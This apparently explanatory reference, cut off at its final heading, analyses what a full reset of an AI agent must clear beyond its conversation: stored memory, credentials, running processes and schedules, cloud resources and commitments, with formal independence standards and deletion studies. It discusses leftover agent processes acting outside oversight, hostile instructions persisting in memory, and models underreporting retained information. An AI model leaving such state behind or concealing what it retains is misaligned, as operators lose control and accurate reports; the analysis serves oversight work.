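# What a Complete Reset of an AI Agent Must Remove Beyond Its Context Window

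## The parts of an AI agent and what ending its conversation removes

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It can edit files, run programs, call online services and write to people, and it may work for days on a long task. Each run, from the first input to the end, is one instance of the agent. A reset ends one instance and starts another.

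The simplest way to reset an agent is to clear its conversation, which removes the text the model works from. But a long-running agent has usually also created things outside the conversation, such as files, logins, programs, rented servers and orders. The next instance may read or use these leftovers, or work alongside them with no sign that they exist. A fresh start is a run that the earlier one influences only through material the operator has examined and deliberately passed on, so it requires more than clearing the conversation.

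### How an agent runs

A language model keeps nothing between calls. If it appears to remember a question from ten minutes ago, another program has sent it that question again. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes. A local program holds the conversation history, executes the tools and manages any further processes the agents start. The model runs on a remote server, and Ke calls it a "stateless cognitive oracle". Every request has to carry the whole context, and the model replies with a choice of tool to use next. Because the local program holds the state of the task, an operator can swap the model without losing it.

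It also means the operator has nothing to wipe in the model itself. Everything that changes between day one and day ten of a task is outside the model, unless the provider trains a later model on the transcript.

The harness is the program around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes it as the runtime environment that hosts an agent's memory, its reusable skills and its connections to other systems. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also calls Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a harness. Before each call, the harness assembles the model's input. This input has to fit in the context window, which is the text a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Claude Code fills that window with the conversation so far, the contents of files, the output of commands, standing instructions and notes from earlier sessions, so the user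 may have typed only a small part of it.

Tools also work through the context window. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The model generates text that encodes a function call, such as a shell command. The harness intercepts the call, executes it and appends the result to the context window, and the model continues from the longer text. When a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, using each result to decide the next step.

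A tool call adds text to the window and often makes a change outside it that remains when the text is deleted. If a command rents a server, the window gains a line with the server's address, but deleting that line leaves the server running and the bill growing. Claude Code can undo file edits because it takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. Anthropic states that Claude Code cannot take such snapshots of actions on databases, online services or deployments, and leaves users to control those actions beforehand through permission rules.

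### Six layers of state

The state an agent builds up during a run falls into six layers, which differ in where they are physically stored and therefore in who can delete them.

The first is conversation context, which consists of the instructions, messages and tool results of the current run, such as an error log the agent read an hour ago. The model provider's server receives this text with every call, but the harness keeps the lasting copy. Claude Code writes it to plain text files on the user's disk. ChatGPT keeps it in the account's chat history on OpenAI's servers.

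Stored memory is text or data saved outside the context window that the harness can load into a later one. Claude Code, for example, keeps automatic notes in a file on the local disk and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. Stored memory includes more than features with "memory" in their names. Zhang and colleagues also count rule files, documentation and the agent's by-products, including patches and saved tool output, because later sessions read them again.

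A credential is a key, token, certificate or login session that gives its holder access to a system. For example, a developer's GitHub login leaves a token on the machine, and Claude Code looks for that token when it displays the status of a code change. The agent's machine has a copy of the credential, but the identity service that issued it has the record that makes it valid, and deleting the copy does not affect that record.

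Running processes are programs that an operating system is executing in the memory of the machine that started them. A typical example is a development server that an agent launches to test a website. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a background command that the main conversation started keeps running after the agent gives its final response.

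This layer also includes triggers, which are stored rules that start a program or an agent at a set time or after a set event. A trigger keeps work going even though nothing runs between firings. How long it lasts depends heavily on where it is stored. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* compares three arrangements for Claude Code. A task set up inside a session fires only while the program is open and idle, and a recurring one expires after seven days. A desktop schedule needs the machine to be on but doesn't need an open session. A cloud schedule needs neither because, by default, it runs on computers that Anthropic manages.

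Provisioned infrastructure covers the servers, functions, databases, accounts and other resources that the agent created or had others create. One example is a function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs a customer's code on demand. These resources are in a cloud account, on the cloud company's hardware, and the account holder pays for them whether or not any agent is still running.

The last layer is commitments, which are promises, orders, bookings or agreements with an outside party that create an expectation or a duty. If an agent orders packaging from a wholesaler, the order is in the wholesaler's records and perhaps in somebody's inbox, where no command the operator runs can delete it.

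### What common operations clear

Vendors give users several operations that look like a reset, and their documentation as of December 2026 shows how far each one goes.

A new ChatGPT chat starts without the text of the old one, but it has access to memory if the user has that switched on. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from chat history, so a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and past chats still contain the information after the user deletes the memory. To remove something fully, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat that first mentioned it, and any copies in archived chats, files or connected apps. Disconnecting an app ends future access but does not delete the conversations that already used the app's content. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds that a separately saved file remains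 after the user deletes its chat.

Claude Code's `/clear` command, also available as `/reset`, starts a new conversation with empty context but keeps project memory, according to Anthropic's *Commands*. The standing instructions and automatic notes therefore load again into the new session. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* gives 30 days as the default retention period for transcripts, and until then a user can resume the old session. Resuming also restores any goal that was active when the session ended and many of its unexpired scheduled tasks. Deleting a background session with `claude rm` leaves its transcript on disk, and the user can still resume it. A separate command, `claude purge`, removes a project's transcripts.

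The documentation is less direct about what `/clear` does to background commands that the agent has left running. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* says they are cleaned up when Claude Code exits. Since `/clear` does not exit Claude Code, the commands most likely keep running, though this is an inference from the stated rule.

Compaction hardly resets an agent. It replaces the conversation with a summary so that the same task can continue in less space. Anthropic notes that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, the harness also reads up to five recently modified files back into the context right after compaction. Details from early in the run may disappear, but its aim is among the things most likely to remain.

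Many operators run agents inside a container, which is an isolated group of processes with its own view of the file system. According to Ke, an ordinary process loses its memory when it ends, while files persist. Restarting the container should therefore stop the agent's programs but leave its notes, provided the container comes back with the same disk. The restart also erases the conversation if the harness runs inside the container and holds the conversation only in memory. In the hosted product that Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents, the harness runs apart from the sandbox where code executes, and a log of every model call and tool result connects the two. Restarting that sandbox would leave the conversation intact.

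Deleting an agent in the console for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building agents, can leave its code and access rights in place. *Step 6* of AWS's Bedrock tutorial splits the clean-up into three procedures, each in a separate console: one for the agent, one for the Lambda function that contains its code, and one for the roles, which are the sets of permissions under which the agent and the function operate.

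| Operation | Conversation context | Stored memory | Credentials | Running processes | Provisioned infrastructure | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new chat (ChatGPT) | New window; old chat stays in history | Stays; can inform the new chat | App connections stay | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Delete a chat (ChatGPT) | Removes that chat | Saved memories and files stay | App connections stay | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
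| Delete a saved memory (ChatGPT) | Past chats stay | Removes that entry | App connections stay | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Clear context (Claude Code) | Empties the window; transcript stays on disk | Stays and reloads | Untouched | Background commands probably continue | Untouched | Untouched |
| Compact context (Claude Code) | Summary replaces the history | Stays; most of it reloads | Untouched | Background commands probably continue | Untouched | Untouched |
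| Exit the program (Claude Code) | Window closes; transcript stays on disk | Stays | Untouched | Background commands stop; desktop and cloud schedules continue | Untouched | Untouched |
| Restart a container | Depends on where the harness runs | Stays if the disk does | Stay valid with the issuer | Programs inside it stop | Untouched | Untouched |
| Delete the agent (Amazon Bedrock) | No agent left to continue it | Outside the procedure | Roles stay | Untouched | Lambda function stays | Untouched |

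Most of the "untouched" entries follow from where each layer is located and don't need a vendor's confirmation. A command that empties a context window on a laptop sends nothing to an identity service, a cloud account or a supplier. The entries cover only what the operation itself does. An operator can write a script that does more, and a program that depends on a stopped process may fail on its own.

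### An invented example: the shop's operations agent

In this invented example, an online shop gives its operations agent one task, to keep the site fast during a sale. The agent works for ten days. It measures response times and saves a note about them for later. It obtains access to the shop's ticket system to follow customer complaints, and it also creates an API key, a credential that programs use to call a service. It starts a program that monitors the site continuously and schedules an hourly job. When traffic climbs, it sets up two extra servers and a cloud function that adds more servers under load without the agent. It also writes to a supplier and promises that the shop will take a month's subscription.

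After the sale ends, the operator clears the conversation and gives the agent the new task of cutting hosting costs. By then, the first instance has left the following behind.

| Layer | What the first instance left | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | An empty window, and possibly a saved transcript of the ten days | The harness's storage |
| Stored memory | The note on response times | The agent's disk |
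| Credentials | Access to the ticket system; the further API key | The services that issued them, with copies on the agent's machine |
| Running processes | The watcher program; the hourly job | The operating system of the agent's machine |
| Provisioned infrastructure | Two servers; the function that adds more under load | The shop's cloud account |
| Commitments | The promise of a month's subscription | The supplier's records |

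## When a reset counts as a fresh start

The shop's operator has cleared the conversation, but everything in the table above remains. Whether the cost-cutting run now starts fresh depends on how independent of the old run the operator requires it to be. The operator can choose from three standards, each stricter than the one before.

Under the first standard, the new instance reads nothing from the old one. Clearing the conversation is not enough to meet this standard, because the harness can load the saved note on response times into the empty window. Under the second, the new instance also inherits none of the old one's access. The operator may grant the same permissions again through new credentials, but the old API key and the old access to the ticket system must stop working. The third standard also requires that the old run affect later events only through approved carry-over, which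 is whatever the operator has examined and deliberately passed on. Only the third amounts to a fresh start. A reset that leaves the function that adds servers under load in place does not meet it, even if the new instance never reads about the function and has no credential for it.

All three standards exempt approved carry-over, so an operator who checks the note on response times and then hands it to the new instance breaks none of them.

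*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), a paper on hostile instructions that survive in an agent's storage, describes influence between sessions in a way that fits the first standard. Information from one session can affect a later one only if it leaves a persistent side effect, such as a memory, a workspace file or a database entry, and the system then loads it for the model. The system may load it by default or because the agent searches, opens a file or calls a tool. This account works well for text, but a cloud function adds servers whether or not any model loads anything.

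### The third standard as a formula

The following formulation of the third standard is original to this reference. With outside inputs fixed, and for every history h compatible with a:

P(F | H=h, A=a) = P(F | A=a)

H is the old run, and h is one course it could have taken. A is the approved carry-over, and a is its actual content. F is any later event that the new instance or a leftover causes, such as the shop gaining a server. The vertical bar means "given". In words, someone who knows what the operator passed on learns nothing more about later events from what else the old run did.

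F has to include events that leftovers cause on their own. If F covered only the new instance's behaviour, the leftover function could keep adding servers and the reset would still pass. The equation has to hold for every compatible history because the operator rarely knows exactly which one took place, and the agent may have created something that no log records.

Outside inputs are what other people and systems do on their own, such as customer traffic, hosting prices and the operator's new task. Fixing them prevents a false alarm. A busy season makes it more likely both that the old run set up the function and that the shop needs servers next week, so the two would be correlated even if the function no longer existed. The supplier's invoice is part of F, not an outside input, because it follows from the old run's promise, which is a leftover.

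The equation holds trivially if the operator approves a full copy of the disk and the transcript, because only one history is compatible with that carry-over. The equation is therefore meaningful only when the carry-over is small enough for a person to examine. It would also hold if the new instance read an unapproved note and completely ignored it. No operator can establish in advance that the instance will ignore a note, so it is safer to require all three standards together.

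### Noninterference and the clearing of storage

The formula adapts a definition from computer security called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Lecture notes from Purdue University's *Noninterference* restate it for users who share a computer. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if, for any sequence of commands, the second group observes exactly what it would have observed with the first group's commands removed. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the removal as a function called purge. In slightly simplified notation, a system is secure if

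output(run(s₀, α), b) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), b)

Here s₀ is the starting state, α is a sequence of actions, and b is the action the protected user takes to see the result. For a reset, the actions to purge are those of the old run, and everything that happens afterwards takes the place of the protected user.

Plain noninterference allows no influence, so it would forbid even approved carry-over. Rushby's report covers policies that allow influence by one route only, such as one where information may pass from Top Secret to Confidential only through a trusted component, the Downgrader. The operator's review has the same role in a reset. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment of such policies. They showed that the order of events matters, because an action may affect the protected side only if the intermediary acts between the action and its effect. For the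 same reason, the operator's approval of a note counts only if it comes before the new instance loads the note.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a definition for agents needs probabilities. Gray (1992) extended noninterference to probabilistic systems, and Backes and Pfitzmann, in *Intransitive Non-Interference for Cryptographic Purposes*, combined probabilities with the idea of an intermediary. In their test, a sender tries to get a random bit past the intermediary to a receiver. If the intermediary blocks the route, the receiver should guess the bit correctly no more than half the time, plus a small permitted error. Backes and Pfitzmann also point out that two pieces of data may each contain no information about a secret and still reveal it when combined, so an operator who approves carried-over notes one at a time can miss what they reveal together.

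An earlier run can also abuse a route the operator has approved. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, gives the example of a program that may publish the average of employees' salaries but nothing else about them. In a "laundering attack", the program first overwrites every salary with one person's, so the published average is that person's pay. The paper's definition rejects the attack because two sets of original salaries with the same average could produce different outputs. The shop's operator faces a similar risk after approving "average response time" as carry-over, because the old run may have picked the measurements that make the best case for more servers. *Declassification* (2009) classifies research on deliberate release by what information a system releases, who releases it and where. An approval of carry-over could usefully likewise record which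 version of which file may be carried over, who approved it and where it enters the new run.

A more practical precedent is the object reuse rule, which requires system designers to clear storage before another user gets it. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*, a US government document, traces the rule to penetration tests from about 1969 to 1973. Testers found that systems typically didn't clear a user's working memory at the end of a session, so the next user could read it. Designers can clear storage when the system releases it or just before the system assigns it again, but waiting leaves old data in the free pool, which then needs protection. The guide warns about places that designers forget, such as the registers of a new coprocessor or a cache that still serves a deleted file. It says the critical step is to identify the low-level objects that make up each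 thing the user sees.

The Open Group's *COE Security Software Requirements Specification* (2003) repeats the rule for disk and memory, and includes encrypted information. Both versions also require the system to revoke "all authorizations" to the stored information, and the guide explains that clearing the storage satisfies this requirement. The rule limits what the next user can read, so it corresponds to the first standard, although the phrase "all authorizations" sounds like the second. It does not cover the earlier user's access to other systems, or programs that are still running.

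### A worked example with invented probabilities

Suppose the operator wants to know how likely the shop is to gain at least one server next week, given ordinary traffic. Two old runs had the same approved carry-over, but one left behind everything in the shop's table, including the function that adds servers, while the other removed all of it before ending. After the second run, the chance is 5%, because the new instance might rent a server on its own.

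After the untidy run there are five further routes to a new server, each with its own invented chance for the week:

- The old conversation, if it is still in the window, argues for spare capacity (20%).
- The stored note has a similar effect (10%).
- The old API key lets the new instance rent servers without asking (10%).
- The watcher program and the hourly job can request a server when the site slows down (20%).
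- The cloud function adds one under load (50%).

If the routes work independently, the chance that none of them adds a server is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 25%, so the chance that at least one does is about 75%. Clearing a layer removes its factor from the product.

| Layers cleared so far | Chance after the untidy run | Chance after the tidy run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5% | 70 points |
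| Conversation context | 69% | 5% | 64 points |
| Also stored memory | 66% | 5% | 61 points |
| Also credentials | 62% | 5% | 57 points |
| Also running processes | 53% | 5% | 48 points |
| Also provisioned infrastructure | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Also commitments | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The reset meets the first standard once stored memory is gone and the second once the old credentials stop working. The two sides of the comparison are then 62% and 5%, so 57 of the original 70 points remain. If the two histories were equally likely, P(F | A=a) would be 33.5%, which is far from both figures, so the equation fails badly. The size of each step depends on the invented numbers, and a function that rarely runs would matter less. In a real system the routes would also affect one another; for example, revoking the API key might disable an hourly job that relies on it.

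Commitments make no difference in the table because the supplier's subscription adds no servers. If the event were a payment to that supplier next month, the gap would not reach zero until the operator cancelled the subscription or accepted it as carry-over. A gap of zero for one event therefore does not establish a fresh start, because the equation has to hold for every event F.

### What the survey of always-on agents adds

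*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions. Under its definition, an agent that runs once a day is always-on if it acts on stored state, while one that runs continuously but wipes everything between requests is not.

The survey divides what persists into three parts. Object state is what the agent carries forward, such as facts, preferences, skills, open tasks and trigger conditions. The governance envelope determines whether any of this may influence an action, and includes permissions, credentials, records of origin and the means of deletion and rollback. External commitments are effects already in the world, such as messages, payments and database rows. This report instead sorts state by location, into six layers. The survey has no separate category for running programs and rented servers, which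 fit best under external commitments.

Ding and colleagues then describe each item of state along six axes. Applied to the shop's leftover API key, they look like this.

| Axis | Question | The shop's API key |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the item to influence an action? | The sale task, which is over |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times may it serve? | Keeping the site fast during the sale |
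| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | The issuing service can revoke it |
| Provenance | Which source and steps produced it? | The first instance created it; perhaps only the transcript explains why |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo the decisions it led to? | Only where a log ties an action to the key |
| Actionability | Is it evidence to weigh, or something that can act? | It gives direct power to act |

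The survey also sets out five invariants, properties that should hold however the state changes. Authority monotonicity means that an item may influence an action only under permission that is still current, and that this permission never silently widens again. Scope non-expansion places a similar limit on the tasks and users an item may serve. Deletion propagation requires a deletion to reach every copy and summary made from the item. Provenance preservation means that a summary keeps enough information about its origin for someone to check it later. Rollback traceability means that every action links back to the records that justified it.

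Ding and colleagues say that an agent that resets between tasks satisfies all five "vacuously", because no state survives that could violate them. They mean an agent that discards everything when a task ends, but clearing the context of the shop's agent discards only the window. The API key still works although the sale that justified it is over, which breaks the rule on authority. The new task can also use the ticket access that the agent obtained to follow complaints, so scope has widened. Clearing the context can even harm provenance and traceability. If no transcript survives, the operator may have no record of why the two extra servers exist or which decision led to them.

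The survey's counts suggest that research has paid less attention to undoing state than to building it up. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it. Only 72 address authority, and 27 expose any rollback mechanism. None reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. The figure of 27 also covers three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. A complete reset depends most on undoing outside effects, which even fewer works support.

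These figures are estimates. Ding and colleagues call their collection a scoped map, not a census, and their searches may have missed relevant work that uses different vocabulary. They did search deliberately for work on rollback, authority and deletion, so the low numbers are unlikely to result from neglecting those topics. The labels are less reliable. In a check on 236 works, two coders agreed on the rollback label for only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked. The figure of 27 could easily change by several works, but a tenfold difference between retrieval and rollback would remain.

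### Four hard cases

In the first case, an operator sets up a machine with no files from the old run, but the new agent finds an old login token in the machine's keychain. The agent has read nothing the old instance wrote, so the reset meets the first standard, but it fails the second. It probably fails the third too, because what the new instance can do depends on what the old one obtained. The result changes if the operator issues a new token with the same permissions. The new access then comes from the operator's decision and would be the same whatever the old run had done.

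An agent with an empty memory feature may still work in a repository full of the old instance's notes, which are also stored memory. Their influence is conditional, in the terms of *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, because a note has no effect until the agent opens it. But coding agents routinely search the repository, so the operator should assume that the agent will open the notes. The reset fails the first standard unless someone has reviewed them.

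A code change that a person has reviewed and merged is the clearest example of approved carry-over. The new instance may build on it, and the shop's site may behave differently for years because of it, without violating the third standard. The approval covers only what the reviewer examined, not an unmerged branch, a comment thread or a secret that the old instance added to the build system. The formula also doesn't measure how good the review was, so if the reviewer overlooks a line that rents servers, the influence still passes through the approved route. Rushby likewise treats what trusted intermediaries must do as a separate problem.

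In the last case, which lies outside the operator's own systems, the model provider keeps the old run's transcripts and trains a later model on them, and the shop's next instance uses that model. The new instance reads no old text and holds no old credential, but the old run may still affect its behaviour through the model's weights. Strictly, this fails the third standard, and the operator cannot fix it by approval because nobody can examine how one transcript changed the weights. A single transcript in a very large training set may change almost nothing, but a model tuned mainly on the shop's own transcripts could repeat the old run's habits. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, show that a provider can limit the effect with differential privacy, a training method that bounds how much any one person's data can change the result.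 Under their definition of deletion, a model trained this way needs no update when somebody asks for erasure, within a stated error.

### Is the third standard too strict?

One objection is that the third standard is unattainable because useful work always leaves traces. The shop wants its site to stay fast, and customers who had a good experience during the sale may come back. No reset could or should reverse these effects.

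Research on data deletion has addressed a similar problem. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) defines deletion formally. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the definition requires that outsiders cannot tell whether a person deleted their data or never took part. They object that no public bulletin board could meet this requirement, since other people read the posts. They propose that, after a deletion, the system's behaviour should depend on the data only insofar as the data has already affected other parties. For example, if Bob has copied Alice's post, his copy may stay up after she deletes the original.

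The third standard also does not require the world to look as if the first instance had never run. It treats returning customers as an outside input, and it treats wanted results, such as faster code, as carry-over. It is stricter about commitments than the definition by Cohen and colleagues, which would accept the supplier's later invoice as an effect on another party. The third standard is stricter because an operator can cancel a promise or knowingly take it over.

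Exact equality is also unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues allow small errors in their definition, as Backes and Pfitzmann do in theirs, and a reset can have a tolerance ε. For any two histories h and h′ compatible with the same carry-over:

|P(F | H=h, A=a) − P(F | H=h′, A=a)| ≤ ε

With a tolerance of three percentage points, a reset would pass if it missed a log file that raises the chance of a new server from 5% to 6%, but not if it missed the cloud function.

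The objection is stronger when it concerns proof. Purdue University's notes call noninterference elegant but say it may be difficult to apply to real systems. The formula is difficult to apply too, because an operator cannot check every event against every possible history, and tests for leftover influence can only sample them. The formula is more useful for finding routes the operator has overlooked than for certifying that none remain.

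A second objection, often correct, is that a weaker standard is enough for routine changes of task. A developer whose agent moves from one failing test to the next in the same repository usually wants it to keep its notes and login, and a full teardown would waste time. Ding and colleagues consider a related argument that rollback may be rare because most agent state is disposable, and that authority may get little attention because many agents work for a single trusted user. They accept that their demands do not apply to short-lived state, but maintain them for state that persists and has consequences.

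The old instance's abilities are therefore a better guide than how routine the new task seems. If it could only read files and write to a temporary disk that the operator has since destroyed, clearing what it wrote may satisfy all three standards, because it had no other way to affect later events. The shop's agent could rent servers, create keys and write to suppliers. Its new task of cutting costs also conflicts with the old one, since a function that adds servers raises those costs. Meeting only the first two standards would keep the most expensive leftover running.

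## Stored memory and other text that a new instance reads

Even the first standard, under which the new instance reads nothing the old one wrote, requires more than emptying a memory feature. An agent that works for ten days writes in many places, most of them ordinary files and services. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) uses the term "persistent carrier" for any stored object whose content can outlast a session and later reach a language model or another program that acts on what it reads. Its examples include instruction files, profiles, daily notes, lists of scheduled tasks, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs. A code comment fits this definition as well as an entry in a memory database does, because a model may read either one later.

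In the invented shop example, the first instance could have left text in all of these places:

| Place | What the old run might have left there | Usual route back |
|---|---|---|
| Memory database | "The shop needs four servers" | Similarity search |
| Summary | A recap of day six of the sale | Loaded at start, or similarity search |
| Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md | A line telling agents to keep four servers | Loaded at start |
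| Saved skill | A procedure for adding servers | Name at start, the rest on demand |
| Workspace notes | A text file of response times | Imported by another file, or opened while working |
| Code comment | A warning not to lower the server count | Opened while working |
| Log | The agent's reasons for each change | Opened while working |
| Ticket | A reply promising a customer faster pages | Opened through a tool |
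| Memory shared with other agents | The customer-service agent's copy of the advice | Similarity search, or a message |

### Routes back into the context window

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on the Memorix memory system, explain that the harness finds instruction files and inserts them in full before the agent's first step. These files are usually in the code repository, so emptying the memory database does not remove them. Which files load depends on the harness. In one test, the researchers gave Claude Code nine tasks that each depended on a written rule, and ran each task four times. Claude Code followed the rule in 32 of 36 runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md, but in only 14 of 36 when it was renamed AGENTS.md, which Claude Code did not load. An AGENTS.md file left over from the old run may therefore have no effect for months, then take effect when the operator switches to a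 harness that loads it.

An instruction file can also import other files by including a line with each file's path, which the harness replaces with that file's contents at load time. An operator who checks AGENTS.md sees the path but not the imported text. That text may be in a file with an ordinary name such as `performance.md`, outside anything the product labels as memory.

Other text loads only under certain conditions. An instruction file in a subdirectory loads when the agent works on files in that directory. For a skill, which is a saved procedure for a type of task, the harness first inserts only the name and a description, and the agent fetches the rest if it considers the skill relevant. An operator who inspects the context at the start of the new run will not see the full text of either. Skills can also rebuild memory that the operator has deleted. Zhou and colleagues point out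 that running a skill leaves traces that later become memory, and that memory affects which skills the agent uses.

Many memory databases rely on similarity search. The harness turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and keeps it in an index. When a new task arrives, the harness embeds the task too and adds the entries with the closest embeddings to the context. The shop's new task of cutting hosting costs is close in meaning to an old note about servers, so the search will probably find the note. Emptying the database prevents this kind of retrieval only if the agent has no other index to search, such as one that covers project documents.

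A quick test may not reveal an entry the operator missed, because retrieval is uneven. In the Memorix experiments, the best existing system returned 79% of a project's shared memory in the first search of every related task, and the memory layer mem0 returned 58%. A leftover entry might not appear until after the first few sessions.

The agent may also read text while it works, such as a comment in the repository, a log that helps explain an error, or an old ticket. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent can reacquire deleted information through its tools, even if nothing remains in its memory. Shared memory causes a similar problem. If the shop's customer-service agent has saved the advice about four servers, wiping the operations agent's memory leaves that copy in place, and the next message between the two can return it to the operations agent. A scheduled job can also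 start the new instance with a prompt that the old one wrote.

### What remains after someone deletes a note

Suppose on day six the shop's agent saved this note: "Pages take three seconds on two servers and under one second on four." The memory software extracted a fact from it, included it in a summary of the day and made an embedding for search. The agent later wrote a skill for busy periods, with the instruction to rent servers until there are four. After the sale, the operator deletes the note.

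| Copy | State after the deletion | How it could reach the new instance |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | Gone from search; the text may remain in the database file | Direct access to the file |
| Extracted fact, "The shop needs four servers" | Complete | Similarity search |
| Summary of day six | Complete | Loaded at start, or similarity search |
| Embedding of the note | Often still in the index file | Not through normal search; software may turn part of it back into text |
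| Cached search result | Complete until it expires | A repeated query |
| Last night's backup | Complete | Someone restores it |
| Skill for busy periods | Contains the number four but not the measurements | The agent prepares for a busy period |

The extracted fact and the skill are less accurate than the note because they turned the two measurements it reported from a sale into a general rule.

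Real memory software leaves similar traces of deleted text. For *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) read the code of mem0 and found that its delete operation writes the old text into a history table. Deleted rows can also stay in the unused pages of a database file.

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into three systems that store embeddings and then tried to delete 500 of them. ChromaDB no longer returned the 500 records, but its index file still contained all their embeddings. The FAISS index tested has no delete function, and Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that it keeps the data too. Software that converts embeddings into text recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from a separate set of 98 biographies. It recovered almost nothing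 from a set of intensive-care notes, so the risk depends heavily on the type of text.

A trace of a deleted note that only someone who stole the raw files could read is a serious privacy failure, but it matters less for a reset than a summary that the harness loads every morning. It still matters somewhat, because an agent with shell access can open a database file, and restoring a backup brings back the whole note.

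### How often deleted information comes back

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an agent a made-up secret code, built a summary of its records and then deleted the record with the code. Asked one direct question, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar types of secret. The code never appeared in matched control runs, where the agent had not received it. The summary joined the original records together, so a high rate is unsurprising. A harder variant left no complete copy of the code, only its three parts in separate records and a public rule for combining them. Three models still reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases.

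The same experiment tested what happens when an agent saves a recovered secret again. In the 76 cases where Qwen had recovered the code, 64 fresh sessions without the earlier transcript produced it. When the harness let the recovered code back into memory, all 76 did. Saving a recovered secret again can therefore make a new instance more likely to produce it, at least for Qwen. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

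Most leftover information is less explicit than a code. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets and placed them in long conversations where other messages implied each secret without stating it. In one pattern, a model has to link a contract with a company, a filing that identifies the company's owner, and a dinner record that reveals whom the owner married. The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from those messages, a model could still infer the secret from the remaining records in 85% to 99% of cases. When they then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from a list of twenty, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to make any of them unrecoverable.

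The assistants' answers made the deletion look more successful than it was. With a store that retrieves whole sessions, assistants revealed the secret in only 17% to 29% of cases after the first deletion. The same models revealed it in 97% to 99% of cases when the researchers gave them the surviving records directly. An operator who checks a reset by asking the new instance what it remembers about the sale could be misled in the same way.

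Asking the agent to forget works poorly too. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 requests to forget into long conversations, then questioned six memory systems in fresh sessions. No system fulfilled more than 1.5% of the requests completely, and most fulfilled none. The test is strict because a system has to withhold the fact under five kinds of attack, keep unrelated facts and, for most requests, still learn new facts of the same type.

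These failures to forget have basic causes. A plain retrieval system stores the request to forget as one more message, and SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them. LangMem did delete material when it ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, but it also lost facts that no request had mentioned, such as the user's street address. An operator who deletes the store directly avoids these failures but still has to deal with derived copies.

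### Deleting the copies as well

One of the five invariants in the survey by Ding and colleagues is that a deletion should reach every derived copy, but few memory systems follow this rule. Only 66 of the 435 works surveyed deal with forgetting at all. The most common method lowers the priority of old memories over time, so a suitable query can still retrieve them.

To delete the copies, a system needs a record of which items it derived from which sources. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, simulated deletions, corrections and changes to tools, and found that six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. Their own method left none by design, because it first withdraws everything derived from the deleted source, and they gave it a complete record of origins. It then tries to rebuild the useful items from what remains and restores only those that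 pass a check. In the shop, this would mean withdrawing the summary of day six and writing it again without the note. Rebuilding often fails after a deletion. Even when the researchers attempted every possible repair, only 24.6% of the candidates passed on one benchmark and 5.5% on the other.

Ameur and colleagues built Linera, a system that uses encryption so that nobody has to find the copies. It encrypts each derived memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model had in its context when it wrote that memory. To forget a source, Linera permanently destroys its ability to compute that source's key. Every fact and summary derived from the source then becomes unreadable, including the versions in backups. In one test, the researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations. An attacker with all the files and current keys could recover 70 secrets after ordinary deletion,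 67 when every item had its own independent key, and none with Linera.

The method also destroys memories that had little to do with the deleted text. If a memory draws on f messages and someone deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of messages leaves intact about 96% of the memories that draw on four messages, but only 37% of those that draw on 100. In the experiment, a 1% deletion erased 3.8% of derived memories when the model worked from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. With whole-session summaries, the loss cut the score for answers to later questions from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the score to 27.9.

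An operator needs this tracking only when keeping part of the memory, not when deleting the entire store and everything derived from it.

### The case for keeping some memory

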